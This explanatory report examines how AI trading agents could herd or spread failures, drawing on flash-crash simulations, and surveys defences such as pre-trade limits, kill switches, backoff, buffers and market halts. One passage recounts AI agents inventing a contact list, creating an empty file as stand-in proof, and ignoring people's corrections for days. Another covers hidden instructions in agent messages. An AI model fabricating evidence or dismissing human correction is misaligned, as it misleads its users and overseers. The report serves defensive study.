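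Suppose withdrawing from a fund always pays 1, while staying pays 2 in nine rounds out of ten and nothing in the other. Staying is better on average, at 1.8. If a program's estimate for staying is 1.8 and it moves halfway towards each new result, one default, which pays nothing, cuts the estimate to 0.9. Withdrawing now looks better, so the program withdraws and stops collecting the results that would have corrected its estimate. When many programs learn this way, they all leave a healthy fund without copying one another.

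The language models never withdrew from a strong fund. When the fund's strength was in the middle range, their decisions became unpredictable because identical models with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do. Anand and colleagues inferred those beliefs by having a language model classify each investor's written reasoning, so the explanation depends on how well that reasoning reflects the investor's decision.

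This result weakens the claim that language models will act alike merely because they share a design. It also suggests that older kinds of learning program may be more dangerous in a run on a fund. But when each language model received its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund's investments, their beliefs became more similar and they tended to take the same action. The Q-learning programs didn't respond to this information.

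Wang and Saxena's models may have agreed so much more because an alarming report about a company gives every model the same reason to sell, while the middle range of the fund game offers no basis for expecting one outcome over the other.

### One headline, 400 agents

Agreement becomes dangerous only if the market can't absorb the resulting orders. Wang and Saxena tested this by simulating an hour in which agents traded one asset with a true value of $100. Value traders took the other side, buying 80 shares per second for each dollar the price was below $100 and selling when it was above. Each share that others sold lowered the price by $0.0004, or by up to five times as much when prices had recently been volatile. The increase imitated the loss of liquidity in 2010.

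Under these rules, the speed of selling matters more than the total. When shares are sold at a steady 200 per second, there are enough buyers at about $97.50, because 2.5 × 80 = 200. In the simulation, a program that sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes (200 per second) lowered the price by 2.6%. One that sold 220,000 shares over five minutes (733 per second) lowered it by 9.2%, roughly the size of the fall in 2010.

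Each AI agent managed 300 shares for one small investor and made a decision every 240 seconds. Wang and Saxena chose this interval because TradingAgents, a popular academic design in which several language models discuss each trade, took at least that long in their own runs. The agents started at different points in the cycle. They bought or sold with the probabilities measured in the earlier tests, and always sold all their shares in one order. Wang and Saxena ran each setting 50 times and counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash.

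Ten minutes into the hour, a false report of an investigation reached about 14 in 15 agents. The market crashed in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200, and every run with 300 or more. Results for the other two models were within eight percentage points of these. In one run with 400 agents, the price stayed at $100 for four minutes while the agents processed the report, then fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes.

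The 200 agents held 60,000 shares in total, half as many as the ten-minute program sold. But those who received the report sold within one cycle, at an average of about 233 shares per second. By the simple calculation above, these sales should lower the price by about 3%. The simulated price fell further, partly because volatility made each sale move the price more. When Wang and Saxena removed this effect of volatility, no run with 200 agents crashed.

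This crash was mainly a common shock, since the agents reacted to the same report and not to one another's sales. Luna's agents ignored price changes and still crashed the market about as often as DeepSeek's. Individual agents were also slow compared with a conventional trading algorithm, which responds in less than a tenth of a second, thousands of times faster than TradingAgents. Their orders overwhelmed the market because many agents sold within the same four minutes.

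Contagion appeared when other sellers caused the first fall. The ten-minute selling program alone lowered the price by 2.6%. With 400 DeepSeek agents in the market, the average fall was 6.7%, because the first drop put their positions at a loss and they began to sell too. In the larger crash, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%, and 800 deepened it to 23.7%. These additional falls would not have happened without the first sellers, so they pass the counterfactual test for contagion.

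The choice of model mattered far more here than it had after the headline. In the larger crash, 400 Gemini agents deepened the fall only to 10.8%, because some bought while others sold, and Luna's agents didn't deepen it at all. An investor could therefore choose a model that seems stable when prices drop and still contribute to a crash that starts with a headline.

### Changing the timing and the mixture

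Wang and Saxena then changed one feature at a time and ran each new version 30 or 50 times. Agents in the rows below follow the DeepSeek model unless otherwise noted.

| Setting | Headline crashes, 200 agents | Headline crashes, 400 agents | Fall in the larger crash, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 93% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Decisions every 120 seconds | 100% | 100% | 24.6% |
| Decisions every 60 seconds | 100% | 100% | 35.9% |
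| Each agent on its own cycle of 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% | 12.8% |
| Five types of investor | 4% | 100% | 14.1% |

Faster decisions made the larger crash much worse. An agent that decides every minute detects the price drop sooner and sells during the same decline, when value traders have had less time to buy. Faster models would therefore not make such a market safer, even though each investor might want a faster model.

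Spreading out the decisions was the most effective change to the agents' behaviour. When every agent had its own decision cycle, 400 agents crashed the market after the headline in only 13% of runs, though 600 agents still did so in 97%. Splitting each sale into smaller orders had a similar effect. With four orders instead of one, 200 agents never crashed the market, while 400 or more always did. Real agents don't share a clock, so the original setting probably underestimates how many of them it would take to cause a crash. A news alert could still trigger them all at the same moment, though.

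Mixing the models hardly reduced the headline crashes, because all three models sell on bad news. But it reduced the larger crash from 17.3% to 12.8%, because a third of the mixed agents followed Luna, which doesn't sell when prices fall.

Giving the agents different instructions had mixed results. Wang and Saxena told some to act as long-term savers and others as value investors, cautious retirees, day traders or momentum traders, who follow price trends. With these instructions, DeepSeek sold after the headline in 67% of cases instead of 100%, and 200 agents rarely crashed the market. But the momentum traders sold when prices fell, so 400 Luna agents turned the ten-minute sale into a flash crash in every run, compared with none before.

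### Which controls noticed

The simulation included a safeguard that might be expected to stop such a crash, a version of the automatic pause that American exchanges use for shares in individual large companies. It prevents the price from moving more than 5% away from its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

After the headline, the pause did not start in any of the 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average used for the limit fell along with the price. For example, if a share drops steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, its average over the past five minutes is $96.80. The $92 price is 4.96% below that average, just inside the limit. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price still fell 8.2% and the agents' investors lost 4.8% of their holdings.

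Existing controls did help in the larger crash, where the same pause started twice per run and limited the fall to 12.9% instead of 17.3%. The rule worked better against a faster fall than against one that lasted about as long as the rule's averaging period. The experiment covered only one kind of pause, and an exchange could set its limits differently.

Wang and Saxena also tested rules that act on the agents themselves and never consult the language model. An order freeze stops the agents' new orders for ten minutes when the price falls unusually fast within a minute, meaning by more than three standard deviations of its normal one-minute movement. Hard limits cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. A different kind of rule lets the agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. The table gives the average deepest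 fall with 400 DeepSeek agents:

| Controls | False headline | Ten-minute sale | Larger crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Second source required | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The second source solved the false-headline problem but didn't help when agents reacted to prices. Hard limits worked well against falling prices, but 6% of the headline runs still crashed because the agents sold before they had lost anything. The order freeze worked against all three shocks. Combined with the hard limits, it kept every fall within 1.1 percentage points of what it was without agents in all 15 versions of the market.

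The outcome depended heavily on what an agent did when it reached its loss limit. The hard limits stopped an agent from trading, so it kept its shares. Wang and Saxena also tried a stop-loss, which sells the shares at the same 3% loss. With the stop-loss, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks, because the first sales pushed other agents past their limits and triggered further rounds of selling.

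The stop-loss was destructive because it removed the delay between a price fall and the next sale. Without a stop-loss, each agent sold only at its next decision, and value traders could buy in the meantime. If 400 agents sell 120,000 shares at once, even the lowest price impact of $0.0004 per share lowers a $100 price by $48. The order freeze didn't help, because stop-loss sales bypassed it. Selling after a small loss is a sensible precaution for a single investor, as portfolio insurance was in 1987.

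The order freeze interrupts trading even when nothing is wrong. In an hour without a shock, it stopped trading an average of 0.6 times among 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times among 400 Gemini agents, because the Gemini agents' own purchases moved the price. Raising the threshold from three standard deviations to five lowered the averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

Wang and Saxena also lowered the asset's true value by 8% to test whether a freeze would trap investors in an overpriced share. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind those who had held their shares. With the freeze and the hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

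These comparisons probably exaggerate how unprotected real agents are. American rules already require brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their open orders. Wang and Saxena found no loss or position limit outside the model in the published code of seven academic designs, but none of those designs could send orders to a broker. Anyone who connected one to a real account would also be subject to the broker's checks. Those checks may still miss this kind of crash, because a customer's order to sell 300 shares they own looks normal, and the danger comes from several hundred customers sending the same order at once.

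### From the simulation to a real market

The simulated market was thin. Selling about $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%, as one would expect for a share that few people trade. Wang and Saxena repeated the main test in markets up to ten times deeper and found that the number of agents needed for a crash grew roughly in proportion to market depth. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every run.

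Those 1,500 investors would be about 1% of the agentic accounts Robinhood reported, but they would all have to own the same share, use models that react in the same way and sell within the same few minutes. If the accounts' holdings are spread over thousands of companies, far fewer accounts may own shares in any one company. A crash is most plausible in the shares of a small company that has suddenly become popular with these investors.

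The agents were also simplified: each held a single share, had no cash needs or debts, and never sold part of its position. Their behaviour was based on only nine answers for each market situation, so chance had some influence. When Wang and Saxena redrew those answers at random 30 times, most estimates of the fall in the larger crash with 400 DeepSeek agents were between 15.8% and 18.1%. The share of runs in which 300 DeepSeek agents turned the ten-minute sale into a crash varied much more, from 40% to 100%.

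They also checked whether using fixed probabilities had distorted the result. For the ten minutes after the headline, they asked Luna for a new decision each time an agent acted, 10,003 requests in all, and showed it prices that already reflected the agents' own sales. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and in all five with 400, exactly as it had with the fixed probabilities.

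Other simplifications make the market look safer than a real one. Its value traders always know that the asset is worth $100, and they never run out of money or switch off their programs, as many buyers did in May 2010. Nobody trades on borrowed money, so there are no margin calls. There is only one asset, so a fall can't spread to others through arbitrage or shared holdings, although real links between markets might bring in more buyers. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* therefore gives good evidence that the mechanism can work, but much weaker evidence of how many agents it would take. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), another simulation study, similarly warns that its results are not forecasts of real crises.

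### The Bank of England's warnings

Regulators' statements about AI agents have become more urgent, including at the Bank of England. On 15 October 2025, Jonathan Hall, then an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He named herding, in which many traders make the same move at once, as something to watch for.

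Thirteen months later, Hall warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). This is consistent with his 2025 statement, because he was then describing the risk at that moment, and in November 2026 he was describing what agents could do. He had raised much the same concerns in a May 2024 speech, quoted in Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, where he said that trading algorithms based on deep learning could make markets "more brittle and highly correlated" and that some might learn to amplify shocks. According to Legal 500, in the 2026 speech he compared AI agents with human ones, who may also pursue something other than what their employers want, and stressed governance and compliance with the existing rules. He didn't call for new regulations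 in that speech.

Other officials at the Bank have gone further than Hall on regulation. After Members of Parliament accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach, the Bank replied in April 2026 that it was already running simulations of AI risks (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In her June speech, Breeden said that agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they responded similarly to the same triggers. She doubted that a person could realistically approve every action an agent takes, and said the Bank was considering whether it needed market-wide controls to limit or stop all trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* calls this a potential shift, after the Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules were enough.

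Her warning depends on how alike the agents are, which the Bank is still trying to find out. Its Project Logos, a collaboration with the Bank for International Settlements, puts AI agents in charge of investment portfolios in simulated markets. Breeden has said that this kind of work, which also involves Germany's central bank, should help identify which features of an agent's design cause herding, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

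## Limits on each agent and on its connections

The Bank of England is still studying what makes agents herd, but firms can already limit what their own agents do and change the links through which a failure would spread. Each of these controls works against only some routes, and each has drawbacks even when nothing goes wrong.

### Pre-trade limits and kill switches

A pre-trade limit is an automatic check that blocks an order that exceeds a set size, price or loss before it reaches the market. It helps prevent contagion through prices, because a blocked order can't push the price down and force other owners to sell. If an error gets past the check, a kill switch cancels the agent's open orders and stops the agent from sending more.

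American brokers have had to use pre-trade limits since 2011. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5 for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers direct access to one. The rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2011), requires a broker to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must also reject orders that exceed its price or size limits or look like duplicates. It must control these checks itself, so a customer's program can't switch them off.

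FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokers' own regulator, describes periodic tests of the checks. The chief executive relies on these tests to certify the checks each year. According to FINRA's *Market Access*, the rule is meant to protect not only the broker but also other traders and "the stability of the financial system". But each broker sets its own thresholds, and the rule was already in force when Knight Capital's server malfunctioned in 2012.

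The European standard, RTS 6, has applied since 2018 to firms that trade by algorithm. It requires limits on each order's price, value and volume, and on how many messages a firm sends to an exchange. If a strategy repeats itself more than a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated employee turns it back on. RTS 6 also requires a kill switch, which the American rule doesn't mention, so that the firm can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders at every exchange. The firm's monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem.

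In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, published a briefing on algorithmic trading for national supervisors. The briefing touches on AI because firms increasingly use it in such trading (ESMA, 2026). According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, trading counts as algorithmic if a computer algorithm determines at least one parameter of an order other than routing, even if a person also intervenes. A firm whose language model sets the size of an order is therefore still subject to the rules if an employee approves the order. The briefing also addresses how the trading rules fit with the EU's AI Act.

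The law firm Linklaters' summary, *MiFID II*, lists AI among the areas where ESMA, the EU markets regulator, wanted its briefing to clarify expectations. The briefing is not binding, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, so it guides how supervisors apply existing duties and adds no new ones for AI agents.

### Why the check should be outside the model

Suppose an AI agent reads a false report and tries to sell 50,000 shares for an investor who owns 300. A separate program that limits sales to 300 shares rejects the order. That program never reads the report, so a false headline or hidden instruction has no effect on it. Writing "never sell more than 300 shares" in the agent's instructions gives weaker protection, because the error that produced the bad order may also lead the agent to ignore the instruction.

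This protection works only if every order must go through the check and the agent has no permission to change the limit. The check also needs correct data. If the record of the investor's holdings wrongly shows 50,000 shares, the order will pass.

A limit on the size of each order isn't enough, because it doesn't cap the total. With a limit of $1 million per order, a faulty program could still trade $15 million a second by sending 1,500 orders of $10,000 each. A separate limit of $50 million on the running total would stop it in less than four seconds.

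There is good evidence that such limits help contain single errors. In 2022, Citigroup's controls blocked more than half of the mistaken $444 billion order, but the rest went through because the trader could dismiss the warnings. In the simulated market described earlier, position and loss limits set outside the model prevented most of the further decline that AI agents caused when prices fell.

Tight limits block legitimate trades as well as mistakes. Blocking one half of a hedge can create a new risk, because the firm then holds the other half unprotected. A kill switch can also leave a firm exposed, because it cancels orders but doesn't close existing positions. If many market makers use their kill switches at once, each firm becomes safer, but they remove orders that other traders need, so every remaining sale has a larger effect on the price.

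### Orders that pass every check

Checking each firm against its own limit can't reveal a danger that comes from many firms at once. Suppose 500 firms each allow their agents to sell up to $5 million of the same company's shares. If every firm's agents sell the maximum, $2.5 billion of orders reaches the market without any firm exceeding its limit. A broker can add up its own customers' orders, but it can't see orders from other brokers' customers. Lowering each firm's limit to $1 million would reduce the maximum total to $500 million, but it would also block many ordinary trades.

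Limits on each agent are also weak because one owner may run many agents. Reid and colleagues cite an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which had more than 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 identifiable human owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner. Under a cap of $1,000 per agent, an owner with 88 agents could spend $88,000. The cap therefore has to apply to the owner, and the market has to check who the owner is.

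### Controlling retries

Retry control limits how often and how soon programs repeat a failed request, which helps keep a server's own customers from overloading it. Pre-trade limits do little to prevent this kind of overload.

Suppose 1,000 clients (programs that use a service) lose their connections at the same time. The server can answer 20 requests a second, and each client waits five seconds before giving up and trying again. If all of them return at once, the server answers 100 in the first five seconds. The other 900 retry every five seconds, which amounts to 180 requests a second, nine times what the server can handle. As in the earlier retry example, the server keeps working on requests that clients have already abandoned.

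If the clients return at random moments over 100 seconds, the server receives about 10 requests a second, half its capacity. There is roughly a one-in-seven chance that more than 20 requests will arrive in at least one second, but the server can clear such a small excess almost immediately. The drawback is that the average client waits 50 seconds. The server could have answered all 1,000 requests in 50 seconds if they had arrived evenly spaced.

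The right spread depends on the server's spare capacity. If the server also receives 15 ordinary requests a second, it can handle only five a second from returning clients, so their requests must be spread over at least 200 seconds. Spreading them over 100 seconds would bring the total to 25 requests a second and overload the server again.

Clients usually don't know how much capacity is free, so many of them wait longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four. Clients that failed together would still retry together if they all used the same delays, so each client waits a random time between zero and the current maximum. Once that maximum reaches 64 seconds, 1,000 clients send about 16 requests a second. In *Exponential Backoff and Jitter* (2015), Marc Brooker of AWS simulated 100 clients competing to update the same record and found that adding random variation reduced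 the number of calls by more than half compared with growing delays alone.

A retry budget limits the total number of retries. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes a rule that lets a client retry only while retries are less than 10% of its requests. For the server in the earlier example, with a demand of 80 and a capacity of 100, this would hold the load to about 89 attempts a second instead of 320. In a chain of three services, one original request would cause at most about 1.4 attempts on average at the last service, instead of 64. However, during an outage most requests would get only one try, including some that would have succeeded on the second.

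### Refusing work

Clients outside a company's control may ignore all of these rules, so the server also needs to protect itself by refusing some requests, which is called load shedding. If 120 requests a second reach a server that can handle 100, its queue grows by 20 every second. After 25 seconds, each new request has to wait five seconds, so clients that give up after five seconds get no response. If the server immediately refuses 20 requests a second instead, it can keep answering the other 100 on time.

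An operator that sheds load has to decide which requests to refuse. If a broker's server refuses requests at random, it might reject a customer's attempt to cancel a mistaken order, so it should process cancellations before new orders. Refusing a request also takes a little processing power, so load shedding works best when refused clients wait before trying again.

A software circuit breaker works on the client's side, where it counts failed requests to a service. After perhaps five failures in a row, it stops sending requests for 30 seconds, then sends one as a test. If the test succeeds, normal traffic resumes; otherwise, the wait starts again. This gives the failing service time to recover and keeps the client from tying up its own resources.

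A circuit breaker can make a small fault larger. Suppose a service stores its records on ten machines and one breaks, so 10% of requests fail. A breaker set to open at a 5% failure rate would cut the client off from the nine working machines as well. If the breaker redirects traffic to a second supplier, it may overload that supplier, especially when thousands of other clients use the same settings.

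The 2025 outages support these methods. Google's recovery took longer because there were no random delays between restarts, and AWS's engineers restored their server manager by limiting new work. But these were single incidents in which engineers applied several remedies together, so they don't show how much each remedy contributes.

### Buffers and who pays for them

Even a well-controlled agent may face more work or larger losses than expected. A buffer is a reserve that absorbs the excess. Spare capacity handles work shifted from a failed unit, capital covers losses from unpaid debts and falling prices, and stock fills the gap when a supplier can't deliver.

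Holding reserves costs money, most visibly when the reserve is spare capacity. A service in three zones that must survive the loss of one can run each zone at only two thirds of its capacity, so the company pays for 50% more machines than the work needs. Extra inventory takes up storage space and may become obsolete. Holding more capital limits how much a firm can invest with borrowed money, which lowers its shareholders' profits in good years.

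As with the supply links described earlier, firms tend to spend too little on buffers because part of the benefit goes to others. Suppose an extra buffer costs a firm $1 million a year and lowers its yearly chance of failure from 5% to 3%. A failure would cost the owners $30 million and the firm's creditors $70 million. The buffer saves the owners an average of $600,000 a year, so they won't pay for it. But it also saves the creditors an average of $1.4 million a year, so the total saving is $2 million for $1 million spent.

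Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, similarly conclude that each firm spends too little on preventing cyberattacks on connected AI agents, and that the shortfall is larger at firms where a failure would spread more widely. The two economists work for the Federal Reserve but don't speak for it. Their paper is preliminary and theoretical, and its numbers are illustrative.

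The same problem arises when agents share a limited resource. If several teams' agents draw on one daily allowance of paid requests to an outside service, each agent does best by using as much as it can, and the allowance may run out before the day ends. Reid and colleagues cite simulations in which language models shared a fishery or a pasture. Given neutral instructions, the models quickly exhausted the resource in most rounds, although they could have used it sustainably. A firm that voluntarily restrains its agents just leaves more for its competitors, so Reid and colleagues recommend quotas or prices that apply to everyone.

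Rules can make a firm pay for a buffer that mainly helps others. International banking standards require the largest global banks to hold extra capital equal to 1% to 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets, because their failure would harm many others. Customers can also pay for their own protection, for example by reserving machines in a second zone. This works when those who would benefit know it, but the more distant creditors in a chain of debts usually don't.

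Firms also have to build buffers before they need them. If a shop that sells 100 chargers a week decides during a shortage to keep four weeks of stock instead of two, it orders 200 more chargers when the supplier already has too few. A bank that sells bonds in a crisis to strengthen its finances pushes down the price of those bonds for everyone else. A buffer is of little use if the rules never let a firm draw on it, so the banking standards let banks use part of their capital in bad times, in return for limits on what they pay shareholders.

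### Dividing a system into cells

A buffer absorbs damage, while separation keeps it from reaching other parts of the system. In cloud computing, engineers can divide a service into cells, each with its own servers, database and group of customers. If a service has 100,000 customers in ten equal cells, a fault confined to one cell affects only 10,000 of them. Engineers can also install new software in one cell first and watch for problems before installing it in the others.

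The cells can no longer share spare capacity. A single pool of 100 servers needs one spare server to survive the loss of any one of them, but ten separate cells of ten servers need one spare each. The cells also need more spare capacity to handle changes in demand. Suppose demand in each cell averages 100 requests a second and typically varies by 10, independently of the others. To cover twice the typical variation, each cell needs a capacity of 120 requests a second, or 1,200 in all. A shared pool needs only about 1,063, because high demand in one place often coincides with low demand in another.

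Some connection between cells can be safer than complete separation. Brummitt and colleagues found that a few links between two simulated networks made large cascades rarer. An operator can keep some of that benefit by letting cells share spare capacity up to a fixed limit, so that an overloaded cell would get some help but couldn't use up its neighbours' capacity.

Separation also fails when the cells have the same fault, as when bad data crashed Google's program in every region in June 2025. Suppose that in a given year each of ten cells has a 1% chance of failing independently, and a fault in their common software has a 0.5% chance of stopping them all. The chance that all ten fail independently is practically zero, so the risk of a total failure is 0.5%, and it would be the same with 1,000 cells.

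Nagaraj and Lee prove a more general version of this for AI agents built on one model. Dividing the agents into groups can limit contagion between them, but it doesn't reduce the risk from the model they share. Technical separation may not stop contagion if agents can still influence one another through ordinary messages. Nagaraj and Lee also argue that monitoring can't prevent irreversible harm, but they assume that no review can catch the harmful action before it happens. A pre-trade limit is designed to block such actions in advance, so their result is mainly an argument against relying on alarms that sound afterwards.

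### Separating agent markets from the human economy

Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea of separation to whole markets in which AI agents trade with each other. They call such a market a sandbox economy, and its permeability is how far it and the outside economy can affect each other. Dividing the market into partly isolated sections would lower its permeability, as would giving agents their own currency and supervising its exchange for ordinary money.

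For example, agents might pay each other for computing work in credits, with a rule that limits all owners together to exchanging $1 million of credits for ordinary money each day. If the credits collapse in value, the cap slows the flow of money between the credit economy and the ordinary one, which gives people time to react. But a firm that counts $10 million of credits among its assets still loses that money, and may then fail to pay its ordinary debts. The cap could even start a rush, as owners try to exchange their credits before others use up the day's allowance. An effective barrier would therefore also have to limit how many credits firms own or borrow against.

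Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a fully sealed market would be useless, because agents have to buy and sell things that people want. They also note that no single company or government controls permeability. If one marketplace requires a special currency and another accepts dollars, agents may go to the second. Without coordination, they expect the agent economy to become highly permeable by accident. Their proposal remains untested, and such a market will be harder to keep separate as it becomes more useful.

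### What is safest for each can be dangerous for all

Making agents or firms less alike helps mainly against common shocks, such as a fault they all share. This is difficult because each firm may have good reasons to choose what everyone else chooses.

Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) studied this conflict among banks in *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. A simplified example has two banks and two assets, property and shipping. Each bank fails if it loses more than 20% of its investments. In a given year, each asset independently has an 8% chance of losing 30% of its value and a 2% chance of losing 60%.

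If one bank owns only property and the other only shipping, each has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 1%. If both divide their money equally between the two assets, a 30% fall in one asset costs them only 15%, which they survive. They fail only if one asset loses 60% or both lose 30%, and the chance of that is 4.6%. Each bank is therefore safer, but they now always fail together, so the chance that both fail rises from 1% to 4.6%.

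In this example, the separate holdings are better for society if losing both banks does more than five times the damage of losing one. Beale and colleagues also assumed that damage to society rises faster than the number of failed banks, and found that society can then be better off if banks hold different mixtures of assets. No bank would choose this by itself, because it would raise its own risk of failure.

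The model leaves out contagion between banks and assumes that a regulator knows how risky each asset is. A regulator that told one bank to own property and another to own shipping would be making their investment decisions, and might choose badly. Requiring banks with similar holdings to hold more capital would be less intrusive, though the regulator would still have to measure how similar the holdings are.

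The same conflict arises when firms choose an AI model. Each firm does best with the most accurate one, but if they all choose it, they all make the same mistakes. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend limiting how far the financial system depends on any single model. A firm that uses a less accurate model makes more errors, and one that runs several models has to test and maintain all of them.

Buying from different suppliers may add less diversity than it appears to. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Similarly, mixing three models in the simulated market hardly reduced crashes after a false headline.

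Different models can also adopt one another's mistakes. In 2025 four AI agents, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When a Claude model was asked to look it up, it created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. This is only one case, but it shows that errors can spread through a shared file system between models built by different companies.

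### Controls for agents that work with other agents

The framework that Reid and colleagues prepared for the Australian government collects controls for situations like this. Some resemble the controls used in conventional trading, but AI agents can start other agents, called sub-agents, and pass tasks to them. A kill switch that stops only the first agent would leave its sub-agents running.

| Control | How it limits a failure | Evidence so far |
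|---|---|---|
| Shutdown that reaches sub-agents | Stopping an agent also stops every agent it started | No trial reported |
| Time limit | An agent stops by itself if nobody renews it | No trial reported |
| Caps on agents, requests and spending | A faulty agent can't multiply or spend without limit | Spending and position limits helped in simulations |
| Fixed message format | The receiving agent rejects an order with missing details | Studies of failures suggest a need |
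| New permission check before each purchase | A lowered spending limit takes effect at once | No trial reported |
| Waiting period before a deal is final | People have time to cancel | No trial reported |
| Mixed models | Agents are less likely to share a fault | Mixed results in a simulation, and failure in the AI Village |

The evidence for fixed formats is indirect. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which about a third of failures in multi-agent AI systems came from poor coordination, such as agents withholding information or not asking for clarification. In another study, a flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. A fixed format would reveal a missing delivery date but not an incorrect one.

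Messages can also carry hidden instructions from an attacker. Wang and Saxena cite tests in which multi-agent systems ran an attacker's code in 58% to 90% of trials. One defence in the Australian framework is to pass outside text through an agent that can rewrite it but has no permission to buy, sell or contact anyone. A hidden instruction may still change that agent's output, but it can't make the agent place an order. Rewriting disrupts many hidden instructions but may remove details that the next agent needs.

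A cap can slow an agent without stopping it completely. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which shares some authors with *Virtual Agent Economies*, suggests first raising transaction costs for unusually active agents or limiting how many requests they can send. Reid and colleagues warn that the thresholds are hard to choose. A cap that is too low interrupts useful work, and one that is too high allows most of the damage.

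Several of these controls also depend on human reviewers keeping up with the agents. If a reviewer can properly judge 20 purchases an hour and the agents propose 200, the reviewer will soon approve them without much thought. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload and slowing or pausing less important agents when the queue exceeds it. They also suggest inserting known errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. Limiting the workload restores some of the slack that automation removed, but it slows trading.

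Who can apply a control depends on who runs the agents. A company can shut down all of its own agents, and members of a marketplace can agree on common limits and waiting periods. On the open internet, nobody has the authority to impose these controls on every agent. If a company's agent orders 40,000 chargers by mistake, the company can stop the agent within seconds, but it can't stop the wholesaler's agent from ordering more from the factory.

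## Rules that stop or slow a whole market

An exchange can stop everyone who trades on it because every order passes through its computers, whereas a company can't stop other firms' purchasing agents. Exchanges pause trading when prices move too far. Economists have proposed changing how exchanges match orders. Clearing houses make traders deposit money in advance so that one trader's default doesn't ruin the others.

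### Halts and price bands

American exchanges adopted a market-wide trading halt after the crash of 1987. The present rule compares the S&P 500 with its close on the previous day:

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

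After a close of 6,000, for example, the thresholds are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. The first two can each stop trading only once a day, so if the index recovers after a halt and then falls past 7% again, trading continues. No equivalent rule stops the share market when it rises.

A price band applies to one stock at a time. Wang and Saxena's simulation used the US band for large companies, which allows trades within 5% of a reference price, normally the average price over the previous five minutes. The band for most other companies is 10%. Both bands are wider for shares that cost $3 or less, and the band for large companies is also wider in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

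Suppose a large company's average share price is $50 and its shares can trade only within a band from $47.50 to $52.50. If the average slips to $49.60, the band stays where it is, because it moves only when the average has changed by at least 1%. If the average falls to $49.40, the band shifts to between $46.93 and $51.87. If the lowest offer to sell stays at the bottom of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the shares pauses for at least five minutes and restarts with an auction.

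The band therefore limits the speed of a move more than its size, which is why it didn't stop the simulated AI agents' four-minute sell-off.

### China and the rush to sell

China's stock exchanges began using a market-wide halt on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. The index reached both thresholds that afternoon, the second about seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached the 7% threshold only about two minutes after trading resumed, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

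The thresholds were unusually close together. After the first halt, a further fall of only 2.1% in the index would close the market, compared with 6.5% between the first two American thresholds. Anyone who needed to sell that day therefore had good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. China's securities regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt sell early and so help to cause it.

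Suppose the index is down 6% and a fund manager has to sell some shares. If she waits, she expects to sell them at 5% below the previous close if trading continues, but at 9% below if a halt comes first. Selling at once is therefore better when the chance of a halt is above 25%, and her sale then raises that chance for everyone else.

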